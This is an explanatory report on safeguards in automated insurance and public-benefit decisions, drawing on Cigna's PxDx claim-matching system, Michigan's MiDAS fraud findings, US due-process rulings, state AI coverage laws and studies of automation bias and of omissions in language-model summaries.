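# Guardrails on automated decisions in insurance and public benefits, and how they fail

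## How an automated determination is made and where the safeguards sit

Insurers and public benefit agencies use software to decide matters such as whether a health plan pays for an operation, how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, and whether a family's food aid continues. An *automated determination* is a decision about one person's claim or benefit that software makes, or recommends so strongly that people rarely depart from it. An *adverse determination* is one that denies, reduces, stops or reclaims a payment or service. Public arguments about them have centred on a few systems, including the claim system of the American health insurer Cigna and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued welfare debts by averaging people's annual income.

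Every American state already automated a large part of its benefits administration when Danielle Citron published *Technological Due Process* (2008). US federal agencies now report 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence across all their work, including benefits, and class 445 of them as "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026).

### One claim, from intake to appeal

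Helen Marsh, an invented patient, had a shoulder operation and then twelve sessions of physiotherapy. Her plan pays for ten sessions, and for more if they meet the test of *medical necessity*, which is the insurer's test of whether a patient needed a treatment. Helen fell after the sixth session and had a second operation. Her surgeon wrote a letter explaining this.

The clinic sends the insurer an electronic claim with her membership number, a diagnosis code, a treatment code and twelve dates, and attaches the surgeon's letter as a scanned image. The form has no field for a second operation. From then on, the claim contains only what fit in the form, and the fall is not considered unless a person or program opens the attachment. A form can also block a claim before anyone files it. Citron describes Florida's online benefits application, which in 2005 had no option for a relative applying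 on a child's behalf, contrary to state law. The website was the only way to apply, so caseworkers could not correct the mistake.

The software then matches and scores the claim. It links the claim to Helen's policy, checks that the clinic has not billed twice for the same dates, and counts the sessions. It may also compare her with earlier patients. It uses the results to recommend paying for ten sessions and denying two as not medically necessary.

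What happens next depends on where in the process the organisation has placed its staff. In some systems, nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect. Citron gives an example very close to Helen's from Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. A provider bills for twelve services, state policy generally allows ten, and the software pays for ten without checking for exceptional circumstances. The provider can ask for a review afterwards. In other systems, a member of staff receives the recommendation and issues the final decision, but this makes a difference to Helen only if that person reads the letter.

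The insurer now sends Helen a notice, pays the clinic for ten sessions and leaves her to pay for the other two. She can make an *internal appeal*, which asks the organisation that made the decision to reconsider it. If that fails, she may be able to seek *external review* by an outside body, such as an independent reviewer, a tribunal or a court. A benefit agency's process is much the same, except that the person is often already living on the money when the adverse determination arrives.

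### Fixed rules, predictions and language models

Quite different software could have produced Helen's result, and the kind of software affects the kind of mistake.

With fixed rules, programmers turn policy into conditions, such as "if the sessions exceed ten, deny the excess." The same facts always give the same answer, so a wrong rule repeats its error in every case it applies to. Many such errors arise when programmers translate policy into code. In Citron's example, American food stamp law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits but makes six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions that refer to still others. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Data matching compares databases to judge whether two records describe the same person. Its typical error is to attach one person's wages or debts to somebody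 else.

Careful drafting of the rules reduces these risks but does not remove them. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined a Dutch city's rule engine for welfare eligibility, where legal experts validate the code and caseworkers make the decision. They still identified wrongful denial and the inability to contest it as hazards, working with eight participants from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups. The study did not measure how often these harms occurred.

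A statistical prediction is based on past cases. An insurer might use one to estimate that patients with Helen's diagnosis usually need nine sessions, which can be accurate on average but wrong for a woman who had two operations. Predictions also mislead when the outcome being predicted is rare. Suppose an agency uses a model to score 10,000 claims, of which 200 are overpaid. If the model flags 90 percent of the overpaid claims and 5 percent of the others, it will flag 180 overpaid claims and 490 correct ones. Nearly three in four flags are wrong, yet the model's designers can truthfully report that it classifies about 95 percent of claims correctly.

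Organisations often look for only one type of error. Citron observed that an agency will probably study the case its algorithm missed and ignore the innocent person it flagged, and that correcting only one type of error builds bias into the system. Similarly, federal reviewers of American food aid sample case files for payment errors, as Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) note in *Due Process on Hold*, and give less attention to eligible households that never get through the application.

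Unlike a session count, a language model can read the surgeon's letter and generate text in response. Its typical errors are omission and invention. It may leave the second operation out of its summary or cite a policy clause that does not exist, and a small change in the letter's wording may change the result. A busy reader is less likely to notice a mistake in fluent prose than an empty field. The mistake may also affect one claim but not the next, so a handful of test cases can easily miss it.

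Real systems mix these techniques. A language model may extract the facts, a predictive model may rank the claim, and a rule may decide it. If the language model omits a fact, the rule is applied without it. Helen cannot tell from the result whether the insurer got her facts wrong, its own policy wrong, or both. Citron considers this a legal problem as well as a practical one, because disputing a fact and disputing a rule involve different procedures.

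### The six safeguards

In a case like Helen's, the first safeguard should be *individual record review*, in which a competent person reads the facts of the case before an adverse determination. *Human sign-off* requires a named person to approve the software's result before it takes effect. Staff *override* the software when they replace its result with a different one, and the *override rate* is the share of results they replace. The *audit trail* records the inputs, software version, output, human actions and reasons behind each decision. After the decision, the organisation tells the person what it decided and why, and an appeal can then reverse the decision.

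| Safeguard | Error it should catch | What it needs in order to work | How it typically becomes empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual record review | A fact in the file that the software ignored or misread | Time to read; the whole file; medical or legal competence | The reviewer sees only codes or a summary, or clears cases in batches |
| Human sign-off | A result that the signer could not defend from the evidence | Authority to refuse; time; a view of the evidence formed independently of the recommendation | Approval becomes a click, and automation bias (the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation even against other evidence) does the rest |
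| Override | A rule or score that does not fit this person | A working control in the software; authority to use it; freedom from penalties for using it | The option is missing, or managers count each use as a fault |
| Audit trail | A wrong rule, bad data or a faulty software update, often across many cases | Automatic recording at the time of decision; access for reviewers outside the team | The log holds the outcome without the reasons, or nobody reads it |
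| Telling the person why | A mistake that only the person affected can recognise | The specific facts and rule; plain language; enough time to respond | A stock phrase replaces the reason, or the letter arrives after the money stops |
| Appeal | Whatever the earlier steps missed | A fresh decision maker with power to reverse; the full record; help for the person | Few people appeal, or the reviewer consults the same output again |

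An override can disappear without anyone forbidding it. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes how American immigration enforcement officials removed the "release" recommendation from a risk assessment tool by changing a software setting, with no formal rulemaking. One study estimated that the change halved releases.

The safeguards in these rows do not each give separate protection. Six independent safeguards that each caught half of all errors would let through one error in 64, but in Helen's case the safeguards are far from independent. If the surgeon's letter stays in the attachment folder, the reviewer misses it, the signer approves the reviewer's work, the log records a claim without a second operation, and the notice repeats the conclusion. An organisation cannot easily give reasons that it did not record, and Citron found inadequate notices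 particularly common in benefit systems that kept no audit trail.

### The right to be heard, and what it costs

In the United States, these safeguards legally come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents on welfare sued because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without a hearing. The city then adopted a procedure in which a caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree before the city sent a letter giving its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could submit a written statement in support. On paper, this procedure included a record review, a sign-off and an explanation, but the Court found it inadequate because recipients could not appear before the official who decided, give evidence orally or question witnesses.

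The city had argued that stopping payments promptly saved public money, and that holding hearings afterward would mean fewer of them because most people did not challenge a termination. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a wrongly terminated recipient loses "the very means by which to live while he waits", which makes it harder to fight the bureaucracy. It required timely notice with detailed reasons, an oral hearing before payments stop, and an impartial decision maker who took no part in the original determination. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people money it did not owe them. The majority accepted that the state would probably never recover such payments, but considered the expense justified.

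Six years later the Court declined to extend this to disability benefits. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

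Roughly, a safeguard is worth having when the harm it prevents outweighs the burden of providing it. Powell reasoned that disability benefits are not based on financial need, that eligibility depends mostly on medical reports, and that recipients could already see their files and respond in writing before payments stopped. A full hearing could come later, with back pay for those who won, but the wait was more than a year after the cutoff. Justice William Brennan pointed out in his dissent that the Eldridge family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

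*Mathews* also contains an early dispute about how to read appeal figures. The parties put the reversal rate at 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions or 3.3 percent overall, and both figures can be correct because they use different bases. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 50 people appeal and 30 win. The *appeal rate*, the share of adverse determinations that people appeal, is 5 percent. The *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, is 60 percent. Appeals have reversed 3 percent of all denials, but nobody knows how many of the 950 unappealed denials were wrong. Powell gave such figures limited weight because appellants could submit new evidence, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then in the file.

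These rulings bind government. A private insurer's duties to explain and reconsider its decisions come from statutes, regulations and its contracts, but the question of what a fair check requires is much the same for both.

Citron argues that automation undermines both the hearing and the balancing test. A hearing is worth little to a person who does not know the reasons for the decision, or who faces an officer inclined to believe the computer. The balancing test fails because the costs of safeguards have changed. In 1976 the main expense was holding another hearing for each claimant. With software, it may be a single expert examination of the code, and every later claimant gains from the repair at almost no extra cost. Let an examination cost *C*, let the repair be worth *b* to each claimant, and let it affect *n* claims. A court looking at one case compares *C* with *b*, when it should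 compare *C* with *n* × *b* (with future benefits discounted to present value). If an examination costs $100,000 and the error costs each person $400, the examination does not look worthwhile in a single case, but over 5,000 claims the repair is worth $2 million before discounting.

The calculation assumes that the experts find a fault and that the repair lasts. This is plausible for a fixed rule but less so for a model that the vendor retrains every few months, since each new version may need another review. Caputo proposes that a sufficiently important change to a model should legally count as a change to the rule it applies and require new process. *The Automated Administrative State*, a law article, argues that asking how to fit automation into due process is too narrow, because agencies' powers rest on their being expert and responsive.

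### The case for automation

Human officials make mistakes too, and they can be slow. The trial court in *Goldberg*, whose words the U.S. Supreme Court adopted, justified hearings by the risk of "honest error or irritable misjudgment" among officials who worked without computers. Frontline staff also make their own policy where the official rules are ambiguous, so two people with the same facts can get different answers. Software applies the same rule to both, at any hour and without an office visit.

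Delay can lead to denial. Daw and colleagues studied Missouri's food-aid call centre, where applicants had to complete an interview and often could not get through. Nearly half of all denials were procedural, meaning the state refused people for missing a step such as the interview, whether or not they were eligible. Callers abandoned 32 percent of the calls that reached the interview queue, and people who gave up tended to ring again, which made the queue longer. The judge faulted both an inadequate automated system and understaffed offices. A mandatory human step in an automated process can protect applicants only if there are enough staff to carry it out.

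Whether software reduces errors should be measured in each system. Citron cites figures showing that Colorado's food stamp error rate rose from about 2.9 percent before the state introduced a new automated benefits system to 7.4 percent a year afterwards, compared with a national rate of 5.5 percent. But she also describes a program that matches school rolls against benefit records and enrols eligible children for free lunches without an application. If that program errs in a child's favour, the child gets a free lunch without qualifying for it. Automating approvals is less dangerous than automating denials, and an agency can automate approvals alone.

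Citron prefers automation to human discretion where consistency matters more than flexibility, where human prejudice is a greater risk than deference to the machine, and where the decision does not depend on individual circumstances. She argues that humans should keep making decisions under policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances. By that test, a computer may count Helen's sessions but should not decide whether a second operation justifies two more.

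Caputo goes further and argues that artificial intelligence could make agencies both more capable and easier to check, by letting courts and the public question large records at much lower cost. The proposal depends on agencies documenting and testing their models, but it addresses a weakness of the older safeguards. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whose work Daw and colleagues draw on, argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, and that accuracy has to come from continuous monitoring of the whole system. An insurer that has kept its inputs and software versions can rerun last year's 10,000 physiotherapy claims under a corrected rule and find everyone in Helen's position, including those who never complained, which it could not do with the unrecorded judgments of its former staff.

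## Reviewing each person's record before a denial

The surgeon's letter about Helen Marsh's second operation can help her only if someone reads it before the insurer denies her last two sessions. Insurers and benefit agencies have a strong reason to skip reading such records, because it is slow and expensive and most of the rest of the process is automatic.

### What a reviewer needs

A review can fail even when the reviewer is conscientious. A reviewer who receives Helen's claim form without the letter could study it for an hour and still deny the sessions. The reviewer also has to understand the letter. An orthopaedic specialist will see at once that a second operation sets recovery back, but a doctor from another field may not. Reading the letter may take two minutes, but clinics sometimes forget to attach it, and then someone needs time to notice that it is missing and ask for it.

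The record must also contain the information needed to make the decision. A computer can compare codes to check whether the insurer's list pairs a diagnosis with a treatment, but whether Helen needed two more sessions depends on the condition of her shoulder. Whether a man lied on his benefit claim depends on what he knew and intended, which payroll data cannot show, so somebody has to ask him. Cigna and Michigan's unemployment agency both got into trouble for using data comparisons to reach conclusions about people's medical needs or honesty.

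### The laws that require it

Under section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The subsection does not specify which documents the reviewer must read. A later California statute, SB 1120, has applied the same principle to software since 1 January 2025. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Bipartisan Revolt Against Algorithmic Denials*, insurers may not deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds under this statute unless a licensed physician with expertise in the relevant field reviews and decides the case.

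Federal rules place a similar duty on Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 bar these plans from deciding medical necessity with software that does not consider individual circumstances, and that a health professional must review each denial made on medical grounds. Plans cannot decide medical necessity solely from a forecast of how long similar patients usually stay in a nursing home, such as the forecasts UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool produces.

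KFF counted nine states that had laws on artificial intelligence in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights. The table draws on Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Further detail on Washington comes from PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, and the Arizona entry comes from AlgeriaTech.

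| State law | What it requires | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, SB 5395 | Only a licensed health professional may deny on medical grounds, after weighing the patient's history, circumstances and provider's recommendation | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | AI may carry out the first review but cannot be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade on medical grounds | 1 July 2026 |
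| Arizona | A licensed physician must personally review and sign any AI-based denial on medical grounds | 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama, SB 63 | AI cannot decide alone, and the decision must reflect the patient's own clinical circumstances | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado, HB 1139 | AI must use the patient's own clinical history, and a qualified professional must review any denial on medical grounds | 1 January 2027 |
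| Georgia, SB 444 | Coverage decisions cannot rest solely on AI or other software tools | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah, SB 319 | The reviewer must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on any other source | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 3114 | A person must make or review every "downcoding" (paying for a cheaper service than the one billed), which cannot rest on diagnosis codes alone | 1 January 2028 |

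Where a law forbids decisions based "solely" on AI, an insurer can argue that a doctor's click satisfies it. That argument is harder to make in Utah or Washington, where the reviewer must exercise judgment or consider the patient's history. An insurer can also deny that its software is AI, as Cigna does. Georgia's law addresses this by also covering other software tools. California's older provision avoids the problem because it restricts who may deny a request and does not mention technology.

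Many patients fall outside the state laws. According to KFF, most workers with insurance through an employer are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims, and the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) generally exempts these plans from state insurance law. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but no federal guidance explains what that means when software is involved. The US Labor Department sued one large claims administrator for automatically denying claims in bulk without judging the medical necessity of each, and the resulting settlement set up a fund for the patients. State laws also tend to cover only medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer decides that a plan excludes a service. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, and KFF says it is unclear whether these protections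 would survive.

### Cigna's PxDx system

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published an investigation of a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna had brought in to find savings, built it with his team more than a decade earlier. They listed tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses that Cigna would accept as grounds for paying for each one. When a claim arrived, the software checked whether its procedure and diagnosis codes were paired on the list. Cigna paid if they were, and otherwise the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to decide claims.

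Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors then signed the denials in batches, without opening a patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that fifty claims took about ten seconds. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in one month and 121,000 in two. Over the same two months, another doctor denied more than 80,000 and a third denied more than 63,000. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their cases.

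PxDx made financial sense for Cigna because it made small claims cheap to deny. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. That was often as much as the test itself cost, so Cigna had paid such claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and its staff estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The savings would be roughly $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost. Cigna went ahead with the change, although it acknowledged in a company presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience".

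Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 because his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor consulted some of his records and upheld the denial because they did not show an earlier vitamin D deficiency. That was the wrong thing to look for, since a patient can hardly document a deficiency before having the test that finds it. Seven months after the blood test, an independent doctor read his medical record and concluded that the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

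Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica it was incorrect to say that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings, and takes place after treatment, so it never withholds care. A provider in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a claim denied this way. The Cigna Group adds that 94 percent of claims subject to the review are paid automatically, that PxDx denials are less than 1 percent of all its claims, and that the system is "simple sorting technology" without algorithms or AI. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company also said that it sends mismatched claims to a physician for individual review, no more than 50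 at a time.

Cigna's percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. If the other 6 percent of claims were all denied, 300,000 denials imply that about five million claims passed through PxDx in two months, which is plausible for a company that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. A high approval rate is also weak evidence about the quality of the denials. The share of mismatched claims that doctors decided to pay after looking at them would be more useful.

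Cigna gave its fullest account of what the doctors saw in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could approve the denial if they agreed. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. On this account, a doctor looked at every claim, but Cigna did not list the patient's medical record among the items reviewed. Such a review could catch an error in the matching, but could not have shown that van Terheyden had bone pain unless his doctor's office had entered a code for it.

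The matching itself is defensible. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, the codes usually show whether it is covered, and a provider who entered the wrong code can correct it and resubmit. Medicare and Medicaid also automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims, as ProPublica notes, but they do not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna told van Terheyden in its letter that his test was not medically necessary. If Cigna had instead written that the diagnosis code did not match the list and invited his doctor to add information, the letter would have been accurate and might have saved him most of the seven months.

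### How much time reading would take

The number of doctors an insurer needs to review denials is the number of denials multiplied by the hours each review takes, divided by the hours one doctor works. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, so one doctor working 40 hours a week could finish them in two and a half weeks. At five minutes each, they take 25,000 hours. A doctor works about 320 hours in two months, so finishing them in that time would take about 78 doctors doing nothing else. At one minute each, it would take about 16.

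This calculation also works if Cigna is right that the 1.2-second figure is wrong, as long as the count of 121,000 denials by one doctor in two months is correct. If that doctor worked full time on nothing but PxDx claims, each would have received less than ten seconds. Nobody can read a medical record in that time, and few people could read a coverage policy. A regulator with monthly counts and staff hours can do the same division for any insurer, without access to its software.

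Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each claim manually would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors. The expense depends on what the review includes. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, an assumed figure, then a five-minute review costs about $17, and reviewing 300,000 claims costs $5 million. The $17 seems affordable compared with the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each denied nerve test. Costs rise steeply if someone must first request the record from the clinic, wait for it and have a nurse sort it. For a $350 blood test, paying the claim, as Cigna used to do, may then be cheaper than reviewing it properly. An insurer that cannot afford to read the record can still pay the claim or ask the provider for a corrected code.

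### The lawsuit over PxDx

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, seeking to represent everyone whose claims PxDx had denied. The most important ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued on 31 March 2025. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The ruling therefore did not establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, or that they failed to read anything.

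Some press reports, including *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton), described the result as a partial summary judgment, which would mean that the judge had decided part of the case on the evidence. The confusion probably arose because Judge Dale Drozd used the summary judgment test on one narrow issue. Cigna argued that PxDx had never processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed the three plaintiffs' legal claims about the use of PxDx.

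Their difficulty is common in cases about automated decisions, because the company holds the records that show which system decided a claim. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged algorithmic decisions. In the resolved cases, plaintiffs succeeded in 1 of 11 when they had no access to evidence about the system, and in 101 of 109 when they had at least partial access. Stewart cautions that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and does not show that access causes success.

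Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide medical necessity, because a doctor approved every denial. Judge Drozd held that Cigna could not reasonably read its plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." The judge rejected Cigna's defence under section 1367.01(e) for the same reason. If the allegations are true, the software denied the claims, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each claim cannot even oversee the software.

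Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the California law. Drozd disagreed and found that the state rule falls within an exception because it regulates insurance. The judge reasoned that insurers in California can no longer offer a cheaper policy under which someone or something other than a licensed professional decides medical necessity, which in effect makes individual review a required part of the coverage.

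The plaintiffs lost their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, and they chose not to amend their complaint. They could still pursue a claim that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and, for some plaintiffs, a claim under California's unfair competition law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The admission matters because Cigna had earlier described the system mainly as a way to pay claims faster.

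By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, names two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. It proposes a deadline of 29 October 2026 for them to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action, and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. The parties are sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*. As of the August filing, no court had decided what Cigna's doctors read.

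### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further than Cigna. For almost two years, it used software to accuse people of fraud with no employee involved. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began issuing these findings in October 2013. It compared what people had reported when claiming unemployment benefits with what employers had reported paying them, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud.

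Many mismatches had an innocent explanation, and the system itself produced some of them. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. MiDAS could spread the quarterly wages evenly across the weeks, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme later did with annual income. For example, a worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, lose the job, and correctly report no earnings for the remaining eight. Averaging makes the wages $500 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden $500 in every week of unemployment. An agency employee who looked at the date the job ended would have seen the mistake.

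The software then sent the person a questionnaire with prewritten answers. The questionnaire often went to an online account people had stopped checking because their benefits had ended, sometimes years earlier. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could receive a default finding of fraud. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages. A federal appeals court described this process as the claimants alleged it in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), and allowed their due process claims against agency officials to continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

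The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015 and later re-examined its past cases under pressure from lawsuits. It first reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made alone and concluded that about 93 percent were wrong. In 2017, it reported on a wider review of 62,784 cases. It put the error rate at 85 percent for the 40,195 fully automated findings and 44 percent for the 22,589 that involved an employee. The 93 and 85 percent figures are both widely cited, and they differ because they cover different sets of cases. People wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid.

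Even with employees involved, 44 percent of the decisions were wrong, which is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so comparing their error rates doesn't show exactly how much the employees helped. The employees may have confirmed that the numbers differed without asking the claimants why.

People whose money the agency had taken sued it in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. That would be about $500 for each of the 40,195 fully automated findings, although only some of the people accused qualified for payment. If staff had spent half an hour reading each file before making an accusation, at an assumed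 $50 an hour, it would have cost the agency about $1 million.

### Reading a summary instead of the record

Organisations can use language models to bring the record back into the process without paying someone to read it all. The software reads the whole file, including scanned letters, and gives the reviewer a one-page summary. This could be a real improvement, because a doctor with five minutes cannot read 300 pages, and a good summary might point to the one letter that matters. Helen's reviewer would be better off with a summary than with a screen of codes.

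Summaries are risky because the reviewer cannot see what they omit. Suppose the summary of Helen's file reads, "Shoulder surgery, followed by twelve physiotherapy sessions. Plan limit is ten." Both statements are correct. A reviewer who suspected that a stated fact was invented could check it against the file, but would not know from these two sentences that there was a fall.

Elham Asgari and colleagues measured such omissions in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They had a language model write clinical notes from transcripts of medical consultations, and doctors compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. The model had invented or distorted something in 1.47 percent of the sentences it wrote, and 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts belonged in the notes but had been left out. The omissions came to 1,712 across 450 notes, nearly four per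 note. The doctors classed 286 of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Better instructions to the model considerably reduced the errors, in some versions to below the rates that earlier studies had reported for human note-takers.

A reader's impression of quality is a poor test for this problem. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Christopher Williams and colleagues had physicians compare discharge summaries written by a language model with summaries written by doctors for 100 hospital patients. The reviewers did not know which was which and rated the overall quality about the same, but they found the model's summaries more concise and less comprehensive, with an average of 2.9 errors each against 1.8 in the doctors' summaries. A busy claims reviewer may well prefer the shorter text, and would not normally have the full record open beside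 it.

Omissions can also follow a pattern that a reviewer would not notice from one person's summary. In 2025 Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the case notes of 617 older people receiving care from a London council, copied each set with the person's gender changed, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma model described men's health problems in stronger terms and more often played down the needs of women whose notes were otherwise identical. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Councils use case notes to decide how much care someone receives, so a milder summary could mean fewer hours of care, although the study examined the wording of summaries and not actual decisions.

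The models in these three studies are now old, and current ones probably omit less. But any summary still leaves out most of the record, and which facts matter depends on the decision. A second operation might get only a brief mention in a general medical history, yet Helen's claim depends on it. A summary used to review a possible denial should therefore start from the specific question being decided and list the evidence for and against denial.

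Machine summaries can also be based on other machine summaries. KFF reports that clinicians now use AI to write up consultations in the electronic record and to prepare requests for insurers. An insurer's software may then summarise what the clinic's software wrote. If each of these three steps preserved a decisive fact 95 percent of the time, and the steps failed independently, the fact would reach the reviewer in about 86 percent of cases. Even the full record may lack something the patient told the doctor, because AI may have written up the consultation.

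State laws do not make clear whether a reviewer may rely on a summary. Washington requires the reviewer to evaluate the patient's clinical history, and an insurer could argue that a page describing that history is enough. Utah bans relying solely on any other source, which gives a patient a better argument because a summary by the insurer's software is such a source. Until regulators or courts decide, it is safer to link every statement in the summary to its source page and require the reviewer to open the underlying documents before denying a claim. In Helen's case, the reviewer would have to read the surgeon's letter, which would take two minutes.

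## Making human sign-off a real decision

Suppose a reviewer at Helen Marsh's insurer reads about the fall and the second operation in the surgeon's letter. The screen still shows the software's recommendation to deny two sessions, next to a button to accept it. The reviewer clicks the button, perhaps assuming that the software has already accounted for the operation, or perhaps because there are forty more claims to finish that afternoon. The software has then still decided Helen's claim, even though a person read her record.

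A signature protects Helen only if the person signing would refuse when the evidence was against the decision. People seldom refuse, partly for psychological reasons and partly because of workload, management targets and the extra effort of disagreeing. The employer controls the last three.

### Automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation long before it became a concern in claims offices. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students run a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, those students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

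Twenty years later, Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested a tool closer to the ones benefit agencies use. They asked 554 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial, and showed some of them a statistical risk score. Seeing the score improved these workers' predictions, but they still did worse than the score alone. They could not tell when the score was reliable, and it led them to estimate higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

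Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with unaltered advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

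Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced.

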